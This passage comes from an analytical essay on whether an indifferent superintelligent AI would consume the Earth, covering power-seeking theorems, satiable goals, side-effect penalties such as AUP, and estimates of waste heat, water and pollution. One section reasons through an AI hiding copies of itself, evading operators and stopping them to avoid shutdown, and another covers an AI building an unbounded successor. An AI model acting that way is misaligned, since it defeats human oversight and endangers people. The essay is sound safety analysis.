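But an indifferent AI would not give up even a tiny share of resources for people's sake. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky points out that Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, won't give you $77 just because he is rich. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI would spare Earth just because it would lose little by doing so. It is not evidence that an AI would have no reason to spare Earth, and people with far less money than Arnault do give to strangers.

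Tipler's argument would be stronger if it were about timing. An AI with a limited number of machines would send them where they gained the most, and if that was in space, it might have none to spare for the Earth. The theorems allow for this, because a cheap lunch can use only resources that the agent's other plans leave idle. But an AI built on the Earth would start with the Earth's resources and would need some of them to reach space. The shortage of machines would also ease once machines could build more machines. Work in space might delay the damage, but an agent that never ran out of uses for resources would have a reason to return to the Earth.

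### Taking something and taking everything

Theorems 2 and 3 prove only that the agent takes something from the region. If the region is the whole Earth, one solar panel in the Sahara satisfies that conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares make a much stronger claim in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They write that if people rush to build smarter-than-human AI, it will most likely consume the Earth for resources.

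Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that in the Bit Universe, if the other regions have at least as many 0s as the people's region has bits, an indifferent agent burns all of the people's bits or all but one. But this result depends on the example's rules, under which every bit yields the same amount of energy and takes none to burn. On Earth, some resources are much harder to get than others. An AI might take the sunlight that falls on deserts but leave a thin seam of ore under a city because digging it out would use more energy than it was worth. The AI would stop when nothing left was worth taking, and the theorems don't determine whether people could live on what remained.

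### Shared air and water

In the model, the agent's smelter in one region can't pollute the air in the next, because each region's state depends only on what the agent does there. In reality, smoke, rivers, heat and ash cross borders. An AI could leave a city untouched and still make it uninhabitable by damming the river upstream, and the model can't represent this kind of harm. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that separate regions are not entirely realistic, since physics has no built-in boundaries.

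This omission makes the model too optimistic about an AI that gets its resources elsewhere. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Unless it leaves a gap for the Earth, the Earth loses its ordinary sunlight, even though the AI has taken nothing from its surface. Moving industry into space could therefore cause harm as well as prevent it.

With regions smaller than the whole planet, the theorems leave out pollution altogether. A single region around the planet would include all the air and water, but then every mine and solar panel on Earth would count as taking resources from the people's region, and the theorems could not distinguish harmless industry from the ruinous kind. Either way, they can't be used to work out how much industry people could survive.

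The model shows why an indifferent AI would use the Earth's resources. Showing that this would kill people also requires explaining how the AI's industry would affect the air, water and temperature.

### An agent with no limits and no opponent

The agent in the model knows what every possible strategy would lead to and always finds the best one, which no real system could do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their results may have little bearing on which strategies a particular limited system would find. They still expect a sufficiently powerful system that roughly maximises utility to strip a region of its resources if it can work out how. That is reasonable for a system whose behaviour approximates maximisation. Thorstad's example of robbing a bank suggests that an agent that also has other goals may hold back.

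People play no active part in the model either. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that it can handle other agents only if the AI has some general way to predict the results of its actions, regardless of which other agents are present. Human resistance could appear only as a loss of resources for the AI. If people could make the AI use more resources in a seizure than it gained, the seizure would not be a "cheap lunch" and the theorems would not apply. The theorems therefore describe an AI that is already strong enough to take what it wants without lasting losses, and leave open whether any AI could become that strong.

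The agent also has no self to preserve, because it exists outside the universe it acts on and nothing that happens there can switch it off. The paper suggests a crude way to include death, as a state of the universe after which none of the agent's actions has any effect, but proves nothing about it. The paper's theorems support the claim that an AI would gather resources, but any argument that it would attack people to avoid being switched off needs other support.

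*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) sets out what a model would need to help test the argument that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. An agent in the model must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything, and some outcomes must represent extinction. The model must also include at least one way a real AI might get around restrictions, such as working through other agents or copying itself.

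The Bit Universe meets the requirement about dismantling, because the agent can burn any 0 or 1. But it has no rule for which bits people need to stay alive, and the agent has no restrictions to get around, nobody to work through and no way to copy itself. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model that met every requirement on their list might be too complicated to solve. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could prove their theorems because their model leaves so much out.

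They don't claim to have shown that powerful AI is necessarily dangerous. They advise developers either to avoid building powerful agents that maximise a utility function, or to choose a function that gives the agent the right incentives towards the places where people live. The second option requires developers to get the AI's concern for those places right. The first might work even if the AI never cared about people, as long as it ran out of uses for more resources before doing much damage.

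## Goals that would stop before the damage

An AI whose goal is to calculate the first million decimals of pi has far less use for the Earth than one whose goal is to calculate as many as possible. An ordinary computer can finish the job in seconds, and after that more chips would add nothing. The goal is satiable, meaning an agent can fully achieve it. Once it has, Theorem 2 of Benson-Tilsen and Soares doesn't apply, because it requires that extra resources would let the agent do better.

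But extra resources can still make success more likely. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an AI that turns the whole planet into computers to prove one mathematical conjecture. Turner explains in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that this AI picks whichever plan has the highest probability of finding a proof, and letting people use some of the resources would lower that probability. Even the pi calculator might have made an arithmetic error, so it has a reason to check its work again on more machines. Whether an AI with a satiable goal stops therefore depends on how it treats very small gains in the probability of success.

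### Surviving on nine backups

Suppose an AI wants only to exist in a year's time. Each copy of it has a 0.1 probability of failing during the year, independently of the others. With one copy the chance of losing everything is 0.1, with two it is 0.01, and with nine it is

0.1<sup>9</sup> = 0.000000001

or one in a billion. Nine servers in nine cities would be enough, and they would use a tiny fraction of one data centre's power.

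The number of copies the AI needs also grows slowly with how long it wants to last. If it replaces failed copies at the end of each year, with nine copies it has about a 0.1% chance of being lost within a million years. With eighteen, the chance over a billion years is one in a billion. An AI that wanted only to survive would therefore seem to need very little.

This calculation depends on the copies failing independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that a single opponent destroys all of them, such as operators with a list of the servers or a rival AI that has found a flaw in the copies' shared software. The total risk is then just over 1%, whether the AI has nine copies or nine thousand. To reduce it, the AI would have to hide some copies, move them out of reach or stop the opponent. A purely defensive goal can therefore give an AI a reason to act against people, even though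 pursuing it takes almost none of their resources.

A maximiser, an AI that always takes the option with the highest expected value, would not stop at nine copies. It would build a tenth to cut the chance of losing every copy from one in a billion to one in ten billion. Each further copy would add a tenth as much protection as the one before, but the gain would never reach zero. Eventually the AI would gain more by guarding against disasters that could hit every copy, such as an asteroid or, much later, the expansion of the Sun, and that would require industry in space.

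The risk of being noticed might stop the AI sooner. If renting one more server gives the operators a one in a million chance of discovering the AI, the tenth copy adds about a thousand times more risk than it removes. But this risk restrains the AI only while somebody can still stop it.

A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. If that means a 99.9999% chance of surviving the year, it needs only six copies of itself. The extinction argument that Kovarik and colleagues examine predicts what happens under extreme optimisation, which is far more than an AI needs to maintain six copies, but not how much optimisation would be dangerous.

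Developers would still have to build a system that behaves this way. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, asked two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to manage simple systems for 100 steps at a time. In some tasks, the model had to keep one or two numbers near a target while random changes pushed them up and down. The model earned a point for every unit it added, but once a number was more than ten units from its target, the model lost ten points for every unit of distance, so adding endlessly would lose more points than it earned.

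In many runs the models behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then failed in systematic ways, such as driving a number far past its target or pursuing one objective and neglecting the other. Both models date from 2024, each did only ten runs per task, and the researchers identified the failures partly by reading logs, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often current systems would fail. But it shows that a model can be given a limited goal, understand it, and still act as if the goal had no limit.

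### Limits in time and place

An AI whose goal ends on Friday gains nothing from a mine that opens next year. A deadline rules out most industrial expansion, because expansion takes years to become useful. It also removes any reason to avoid damage that appears after Friday. If dumping waste speeds up the work this week, the AI has no reason to consider the state of the river next week. A deadline protects people less as machines build faster, because more expansion becomes useful in time.

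Limiting a goal to one place offers even less protection. An AI whose goal concerns only one data centre is indifferent to the rest of the world, and the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model strips a region of its resources under exactly that assumption. The AI can still get steel for the data centre from anywhere, so the rest of the world is safe only if the data centre needs little.

Another proposal is to train agents not to care how long they run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a small game in which pressing a button lets the agent play for five steps instead of two and collect both available coins. A standard agent learns to press the button. An agent trained to be neutral about how long it runs presses it only some of the time, but still collects as many coins as it can in the time it gets. Such an agent has no reason to prolong its own existence, so the argument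 that an AI would try to preserve itself doesn't apply to it.

Neutrality reduces the agent's performance, and the loss can grow without limit if the game's designers put more coins beyond the button. The paper also argues that people should often want an agent to run longer, because it can keep doing useful work.

### Charging an agent for its side effects

Designers could instead leave the goal open-ended and make the agent pay for its side effects. The difficulty is that nobody can list everything an AI might damage. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a method that needs no such list, called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designers give the agent some auxiliary goals alongside its main one, and it pays for any change in its ability to pursue them:

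R<sub>AUP</sub>(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) − λ × [ Σ |Q<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) − Q<sub>i</sub>(*s*, ∅)| / Σ Q<sub>i</sub>(*s*, ∅) ]

R(*s*, *a*) is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Q<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could get under auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* and then pursued only that goal. The sums run over all the auxiliary goals, so the fraction is the average change in the agent's abilities relative to what it could achieve after doing nothing. The weight λ sets how heavily that change is penalized.

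Suppose a factory robot has three auxiliary goals. After doing nothing, it could earn 10, 10 and 20 from them, or 40 in total. If it takes a shortcut through a shelf of vases, it could earn 10, 4 and 14. The changes add up to 12, which is 30% of the original total. With λ at 0.67, the value in the main experiments, the penalty is 0.67 × 0.3, or about 0.2, so the robot takes the shortcut only if doing so gains it more reward than that.

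The auxiliary goals don't have to be well chosen, because an action that wrecks something tends to interfere with many goals at once. Turner and his co-authors generated theirs at random, and in one test five were enough.

AUP penalizes gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown, because staying on lets it do far more than it could if switched off. AUP would also penalize an AI for building its thousandth data centre, since more computers help with almost any goal. It therefore directly discourages gaining power, which a list of forbidden kinds of damage would not cover.

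*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier measure, relative reachability, which averages how much harder an action makes it to reach each possible state of the world. Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, and breaking a hundred vases rules out many more.

Both measures need something to compare the agent's action with. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an agent that compared the world with its starting state took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it. An agent that compared the world with one in which it had never acted rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to be smashed. To avoid both results, the researchers compared each action with doing nothing for that one step.

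Turner and his co-authors tested AUP in five small grid worlds. The agent had to do its task without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. An ordinary learning agent failed three of the tests. An AUP agent with a perfect model of its world, looking nine steps ahead, passed all five. A relative reachability agent failed the tests with the off switch and the vase, though the AUP researchers expected it to pass if it used their comparison and also counted gains. A version of AUP that learned by trial and error never reached its goal when the penalty weight, λ, was above 1.

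### Pollution that takes twenty years

Suppose an AI that runs a factory can save a little money by pouring solvent into the ground, and the solvent takes twenty years to reach a town's wells. A side-effect penalty ought to lower the AI's score for doing this.

If the AI compares only the state of the world just after dumping with the state just after doing nothing, the well water is the same in both. Twenty years later the wells are foul, but the solvent is already in the ground when the AI makes that day's comparison, so doing nothing leads to foul wells too, and the AI is never penalized for dumping it. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem with an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is intact at the first comparison, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent then did nothing.

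AUP accounts for effects further in the future, because Q<sub>i</sub> includes future rewards. Even if one auxiliary goal is to keep the wells clean, though, the penalty for dumping the solvent is small. Q<sub>i</sub> assumes that the agent would devote itself to that goal from the next step on, and such an agent would dig the solvent up the next day. Dumping therefore barely changes the AI's *ability* to keep the wells clean, and the penalty reflects little more than a day's digging. The AI then never digs, and AUP doesn't penalize this because not digging is the same as doing nothing.

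The trial-and-error version of AUP failed the off-switch test for this reason. In a simplified case that Turner and his co-authors work through, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 unit before scaling, because an agent that does nothing now could still disable it one step later. If the penalty compared disabling the switch with being shut down, it would be 250 units at the discount rate in their experiments, 0.996.

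Discounting can also hide the pollution. At that rate, a loss twenty years away keeps 92% of its weight if each step is a year, but only about a fifth of a trillionth if each step is a day.

Both groups propose that the AI simulate two futures, one in which it dumps the solvent and one in which it doesn't, and compare the later results. In both simulations, the AI does nothing after that first choice. Turner and his co-authors compare the results nine steps ahead. If each step is a year, that would catch the dumping only if the ground was beyond cleaning up by year nine. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences at every later step, so the harm in year twenty counts, but the AI then needs a model that can predict groundwater for decades.

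Even perfect predictions might not protect the town. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's own options. An AI that could build the town a filter plant is still able to provide clean water, even if it never builds one. If its auxiliary goals are all about running machines with sealed cooling, foul wells may not affect its ability to achieve them.

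Doing nothing can also be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, an AI that ran a town's sewage works could foul the river without penalty if doing nothing would foul it anyway.

### Tests beyond tiny worlds

Turner's thesis reports that AUP also reduced side effects, without hurting task performance, in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. He adds that he has no method that reliably stops AI from seeking power. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still describes such measures as limited to fairly simple environments, partly because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. That requirement is a problem for groundwater, for example, because nobody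 can observe all of it under a town.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts AUP to agents that see only part of the world, by comparing the agent's beliefs instead of the true state. Nayebi's design also caps the reward for the task and gives low impact much more weight, so that success at the task can't outweigh a serious side effect. He proves limits on how often the agent would break its rules, provided it has learned each part of its goal accurately enough. He reports that the AUP signals work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and that agents working for hours would need richer training data. Pollution over twenty years involves a much longer timescale than either.

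Tests on language-model agents have given more practical results. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, used a penalty modelled on AUP to let weaker overseers restrain a stronger agent, and kept the violation rate close to their target. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a simpler penalty on agents that do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. Among favours designed as traps, the share that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favours the agents granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic checks that reported downstream errors also helped agents find safer ways to do the favours, but in the case of the wells, the first such report would arrive after twenty years.

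### Would anyone keep an unambitious AI?

In the MIRI essay about the Sun, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. He writes that OpenAI would call that a failure and build another AI, and that if OpenAI stopped, Meta or some start-up would carry on.

Yudkowsky is right that companies won't settle for a useless system, but an AI can be useful and still have a limited goal. His own example of tenacity is the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn but has no goals outside the game. He would answer that companies are trying to build AI that can cure cancer and ageing, that these problems demand tenacity in the wider world, and that going a little further will always bring more profit.

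The strength of this pressure depends on how much the limits reduce performance, and the evidence is mixed. Neutrality about running time can reduce it a great deal, whereas AUP did not lower task performance in the Game of Life worlds. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) reports better answers than standard methods from a system that only has to be good enough on secondary criteria but still maximises its main one.

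Companies might also have a selfish reason to accept limits. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable maximiser will cause a catastrophe unless its designers specify its goal in astronomical detail. A system with suitably limited capabilities can improve on the present even with a flawed goal, a result that the paper calls Goldilocks' Law. A company that believed this would prefer the limited system. But each company might still risk building a slightly more capable one, because it alone would get the extra profit, while a catastrophe would harm everyone. Yudkowsky thinks the answer is an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence.

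He also argues that an AI with modest aims might build another AI whose aims are not modest. If a satisficer needs a 99.9999% chance of survival, building a maximiser to protect it might be good enough, and satisficing doesn't rule that out. Renting six servers would be much less work for such an easy goal, but building a powerful maximiser might be the easiest way to achieve something as hard as curing cancer.

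AUP would penalize the AI for doing this if the new system changed what the AI could do later. But if the AI could still switch the new system off at the next step, a step-by-step comparison might give only a small penalty, as with the solvent. Nayebi instead requires every system that the AI creates to inherit its limits. He also proves that no general procedure can tell, for every agent that someone has tampered with, whether it will ever break those limits.

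Yudkowsky's objection about mixed goals is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on what companies want. He expects training to produce goals with many parts, perhaps a hundred, and thinks one part without a limit would be enough to keep the AI expanding. Once the AI had satisfied the other 99, it would put all its further effort into that one. A satisfied part, such as wanting the river to stay clean, could still hold the AI back if expansion would undo it and the AI gave it enough weight.

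He also thinks training is more likely to produce goals without limits than goals with them, because goals without limits are simpler. He offers no measurements to support this conjecture. The drift that Pihlakas and Kuriakose observed is weak evidence for it, since their models were shown the limits at every step and still exceeded them.

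## What machine industry would do to air, water and temperature

An AI whose goal had no limit would keep building industry for as long as more of it helped. Whether people could live alongside that industry would depend on how much heat and pollution it produced and how much water it used. No AI runs its own industry yet, so the data centres people have built are the best available measure of scale.

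### Data centres today

The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That averages about 55 gigawatts, less than 0.3% of the 20 terawatts (20,000 gigawatts) that people use across all forms of energy. The IEA expects data centres' use to roughly double by 2030, to about 3% of the world's electricity.

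Most of the water used to run data centres goes to the power stations that supply them. Generating the electricity took about 4.5 trillion litres in 2025, according to a United Nations University report led by Miriam Aczel. Cooling the buildings took another 222 billion litres, according to an estimate by the research firm Rystad Energy, reported in Down To Earth. Together these come to roughly a thousandth of the fresh water that people take from rivers, lakes and wells each year.

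Data centres can use a small share of a country's water and still need more than a town can supply. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, expect US data centres to take only 0.6% to 1.1% of the water that public systems withdraw in 2030. But data centres evaporate about three quarters of the water they take, compared with 12% for other users, and on the hottest days they often need at least six times their daily average. A representative of the water authority in Newton County, Georgia, said "we just don't have the water" when asked about a data centre that wanted 6 million gallons a day. Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, found that peak evaporation at ten US sites ranged from 0.2% to 134% of the most that the local utility could deliver in a day.

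Data centres pollute the air through fossil-fuelled grid electricity and on-site generators (*Health-Informed Computing*, 2024). The best-measured case is a fleet of gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that powers SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two satellites to track nitrogen dioxide, a gas that harms the lungs and helps to form fine particles. Between April and July 2026, the amount within five kilometres of the turbines was about 50% higher than in the two previous years. None of 656 urban places in the US had shown such an unusual rise in any year since 2020. About 116,000 people live in the affected area, two thirds of them across the border in Tennessee. The researchers estimate that the turbines cause 4.4 premature deaths a year, counting only the particles that form from their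 nitrogen oxides.

The operators could have avoided nearly all of this pollution. Some of the turbines have a catalyst that uses ammonia to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The turbines without one generated 78% of the electricity but emitted 98% of the nitrogen oxides. Mississippi treated the turbines as temporary and didn't require the catalyst, though it required one for a permanent power plant on the same site.

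This damage results from what operators buy and what regulators allow, not from any goal of the AI systems themselves. It resembles the side effects people fear from an indifferent AI, which would pursue its own benefit while everyone else bore the harm. Here, the company gets its power sooner, while more than 80% of the estimated deaths occur outside the state that authorised the turbines.

### Heat

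A catalyst can cut a turbine's nitrogen oxides by about 90%, but no equipment can do the same for a computer's heat, because almost all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat. According to the IEA, one rack of AI servers, the size of a large refrigerator, can give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers. Pumping the heat into the sea only moves it. More efficient chips give off less heat per calculation, but an AI with an open-ended goal would use the electricity saved to do more calculations.

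To see when this would matter, divide the power by the area of the Earth's surface, 510 trillion square metres. The 20 terawatts that people use now come to about 0.04 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, compare this with 2.7 watts per square metre from the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air, so at present the heat itself hardly counts. An industry that released a petawatt (a thousand terawatts) would add

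10<sup>15</sup> W ÷ (5.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> m²) ≈ 2 W/m²

Climate scientists usually estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a warming effect of just under 4 watts per square metre, so a petawatt would have about half that effect.

A petawatt is fifty times the 20 terawatts people use today. At 2% a year, the average growth of the industrial era, energy use would take about two centuries to reach it. At 17%, the rate at which data centres' electricity use grew in 2025, it would take 25 years. If machines built more machines so fast that energy use doubled every year, it would take less than six years. Nobody has shown that an industry could grow that fast, and the IEA already reports shortages of gas turbines and memory chips. But the argument about AI concerns machines that could build turbines and chips themselves.

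Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming by balancing the energy that reaches the Earth's surface against the heat that leaves it. A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so with their values for the Earth the warming is

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q / 238)<sup>1/4</sup> − 1]

where 288 is the average surface temperature in kelvins (15 °C), Q is the added heat in watts per square metre, and 238 is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, in the same units. The table applies this to a petawatt and to three levels of warming that Balbi and Lingam treat as dangerous.

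| Warming | Possible result | Added heat (W/m²) | Total power (petawatts) | Years of doubling from 20 terawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 °C | Noticeable climate change | 2 | 1 | 5.6 |
| 6 °C | Global collapse of biodiversity, if the warming is fast | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| 12 °C | Large areas too hot for humans and other placental mammals | 42 | 22 | 10 |
| 42 °C | The Earth starts to lose its water | 172 | 88 | 12 |

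The formula probably understates the warming, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. Climate scientists commonly expect about 3 °C from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which would suggest 1.5 °C for a petawatt instead of 0.6 °C. At that rate, about 4 petawatts would cause 6 °C of warming, and yearly doubling would reach that level some sixteen months earlier than the table shows. The oceans take up heat slowly, which would delay the warming by some years. Neither correction matters much if growth is as fast as yearly doubling, though slow growth would give people decades or centuries to notice.

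In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt lists boiling the oceans among the ways industrial expansion could kill people. Heating and evaporating all the seawater would take about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> joules. A one-petawatt industry would need more than 100,000 years to release that much heat, even if none escaped to space, but people would die of heat stress long before the sea boiled.

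### Why the source of the power matters

The table assumes that all the energy is new to the Earth's surface. This is true of coal, gas and uranium, whose energy would otherwise have stayed underground. It is also true of sunlight that collectors in space beam down, because that light would have missed the planet. But solar panels on the ground collect light that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, so they add heat only if they reflect less than whatever they cover.

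Suppose a solar panel turns 20% of the sunlight into electricity and reflects 10%. On dark forest, which reflects perhaps 15%, the panel absorbs an extra 5% of the sunlight, which adds a quarter of a watt of heat for each watt of electricity. On pale sand that reflects 40%, it absorbs an extra 30%, which adds 1.5 watts. A nuclear plant that converts a third of its heat into electricity adds 3 watts for each watt of electricity, including the electricity, which becomes heat when machines use it. Solar power on the ground therefore adds less heat than nuclear power in both cases, and far less on dark land. A desert full of panels would still warm the planet.

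Panels also take up a great deal of land. In a sunny desert, the panel in this example would average about 50 watts per square metre over day and night. A petawatt of electricity would need 20 million square kilometres, about twice the area of the Sahara and more than all the world's cropland. An AI that switched from reactors to panels might spare people the heat but take over their farmland. Aczel and her colleagues warn of a similar trade-off for today's data centres in a report that the UN's information centre summarises in *UN Scientists*. They conclude that low-carbon power does not necessarily use little water or land.

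### Oxygen, and living things as fuel

If an AI burned all other living things, people would starve, but they wouldn't run out of oxygen. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Each tonne takes 2.7 tonnes of oxygen to burn, so burning all of it would use about 1.5 trillion tonnes of the roughly 1,200 trillion in the atmosphere. The loss would be just over a tenth of a percent, about the same as the drop in oxygen per breath from climbing to the top of a three-storey building. People in La Paz, Bolivia, live with about a third less oxygen in each breath than people at the coast.

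With the plants gone, little would replace the oxygen that people and machines used up. But if fuel kept burning at today's rate, oxygen around the world would take more than ten thousand years to fall to the level in high-altitude La Paz. An AI might want to remove oxygen because it corrodes metal, but sealing the machines would be much less work. Turning all the oxygen into rust would take about 1.5 million times as much iron as the steel industry makes in a year.

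The carbon dioxide from the fire would matter far more. Before the oceans absorbed any, it would add about 260 parts per million to the roughly 430 in the air today. That would warm the Earth about as much as 2.5 watts per square metre of added heat, which is more than a petawatt industry would release.

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI might burn living things for their energy. He recalls that a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he says he hasn't checked this for years. His figure is about right for average land. Burning everything alive would release some 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules, or 130 million joules for each square metre of land, equal to a little over eight days of average sunlight. A rainforest would yield several times more per square metre, and a desert almost nothing.

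An AI could burn a forest for energy only once. An industry using a petawatt of power would burn every living thing on Earth in about eight months if it had no other fuel. Solar panels on a forest's land would generate more electricity within three weeks than burning the forest would, and they would keep generating it for decades. So the land is worth much more than the wood to an AI that needs a lot of energy. One commenter on Soares's essay points out that an AI could burn the forest first and then install the panels.

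### Poisoned air

Toxic gases are harmful in much smaller amounts than a loss of oxygen. The US one-hour limit for nitrogen dioxide is 100 parts per billion, or 0.00001% of the air, whereas oxygen would have to fall by several percentage points to endanger most people.

How far a pollutant spreads depends on how long it lasts. Nitrogen dioxide breaks down within hours, and Qiang and colleagues found that about four kilometres from the Southaven turbines, the increase had fallen halfway to its level far from the site. The particles that form from it travel much further, and about half of the deaths they estimate occur more than 150 kilometres away. Some of the fluorinated gases used in chip factories last for tens of thousands of years and trap thousands of times more heat per tonne than carbon dioxide, so a leak from any factory affects people everywhere.

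Scaling up the Southaven estimate gives a rough idea of how many people exhaust fumes could kill. The turbines' emissions imply an average output of about 0.6 gigawatts. If deaths rose in proportion to output, a petawatt of electricity from the same mix of turbines would kill about 7.5 million people a year, close to common estimates of the present toll from all air pollution. With a catalyst on every turbine, the figure would be about 800,000. Either toll would be a disaster but far short of extinction. However, the world's known gas reserves could supply a petawatt of electricity for only about a month, so an industry of that size would have to run on something else.

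Its worst emissions would more likely come from mines, smelters and chemical plants, which can give off sulphur dioxide, arsenic, lead and mercury. I know of no sound way to estimate these emissions for an industry fifty times larger than today's, because they depend on processes that an AI might not have invented yet.

Filters and scrubbers catch most such emissions today where the law requires them, so the harm would again depend on whether the AI had a reason to install them.

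### Water

Cooling could use a lot of water. Each litre that evaporates carries off about 2.4 million joules, so a petawatt industry that got rid of all its heat this way would evaporate about 400,000 cubic metres a second. That is about twice the flow of the Amazon and three times as much fresh water as people now withdraw for all purposes. The water would fall again as rain, but not necessarily where people could use it.

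The industry could use seawater or sealed loops instead. Akinade and colleagues report that Google chose air cooling for a planned data centre in Uruguay after a severe drought and public opposition to its using 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. Dry cooling like this uses more power, however. At one company's new sites in Louisiana, evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand by 25% to 35% compared with dry cooling, according to Han and colleagues. An AI that gave no weight to people's need for water would therefore have a reason to use evaporative cooling wherever water was easy to get. The harm would depend on the place. By Akinade and colleagues' figures, withdrawing 14 million litres a day is negligible on the Missouri River but exceeds what Arizona's Salt River can supply in a drought.

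Mining can foul water for much longer, even for centuries after a mine closes. Many metal ores contain sulphur, and when a mine exposes them to air and rain they form sulphuric acid, which dissolves toxic metals and carries them into streams. Copper ore is usually less than 1% copper, so each tonne of the metal leaves more than a hundred tonnes of crushed rock. If copper production grew fifty-fold along with energy use, mines would leave over 100 billion tonnes of crushed rock every year.

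Chip-making needs water far purer than drinking water, which might at first seem to give an AI a reason to keep water clean. Factories rinse silicon wafers repeatedly, and a trace of salt or a speck of dust can ruin a chip. *Watering the New Economy*, a report by the water-technology company Xylem and the water-market data publisher GWI, lists cooling, power generation and chip-making as the three ways AI uses water, and warns that chip factories are becoming more water-intensive.

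A chip factory purifies water at its own intake, so it can start with a polluted river, or with seawater if it removes the salt. The pure water stays inside the factory, while the filtered-out salts and metals go back into the river in concentrated form, along with acids and solvents from the chip-making if nobody treats them. Very dirty water takes more work to purify, so the AI would have some reason to protect the river upstream of its intake, but that reason wouldn't extend to the town downstream. Chip factories also filter the air in the rooms where they make chips, but this doesn't clean the air outside.

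### Losing the Sun

Soares also argues that the Earth would freeze if an AI wrapped the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures a star's light. Whether the Earth froze would depend on what the AI did with the energy.

If a shell around the Sun used all of the Sun's energy for computing, it would have to give off the same amount of energy as heat. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) finds that the outer temperature of such a shell depends only on the star's output and the shell's radius. The Earth, outside the shell, would receive about as much energy as before, but as infrared radiation instead of visible light. It might not freeze, but plants can't grow on that kind of infrared, so people would still lose their crops.

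If the AI sent some of the energy elsewhere, for example to launch spacecraft, the Earth would cool. By the same energy balance, losing a third of its incoming energy would lower the Earth's average temperature from 15 °C to about −13 °C. Spreading ice would then reflect more of the remaining energy.

*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) finds that if a shell of solar panels were built around the Sun, life on Earth could continue only if the shell lay beyond the Earth's orbit. Sunlight would then reach the Earth as usual, but heat from the shell would warm it. A partial shell at about twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, generating 4% of the Sun's power, would raise the Earth's temperature by less than 3 °C. Building it would take nearly twice the Moon's mass in silicon.

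In the discussion below Soares's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that by-products of rapid industrialisation are a much more important and more plausible danger to the climate than a Dyson sphere. His claim fits the numbers as long as the industry grows on the Earth. About ten doublings of today's power use on the Earth's surface would make large parts of it too hot to live in, whereas it would take nearly 40 doublings to reach the output of Peters's partial shell, which is almost 800 billion times the power people use now. If the AI moved its industry into space early on, the Earth would escape most of the waste heat, and the loss of sunlight could become the main physical danger instead.

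## What keeping the Earth habitable would cost, and how much an AI would have to care

An AI could keep the Earth habitable by moving its industry into space early, or by leaving a gap for the planet in its shell around the Sun. Either would cost it some time or energy. Let *c* be that cost, as a fraction of everything the AI could obtain if it ignored people, and let *v* be the value it places on people's living conditions, as a fraction of the same total. A maximiser spares those conditions if

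*v* > *c*

and ruins them if *c* is larger. An indifferent AI has a *v* of zero, so it won't accept any cost at all. Both sides of the dispute accept this, and they also agree that *c* could be extremely small. They disagree about whether *v* would be smaller still.

### The cost in sunlight

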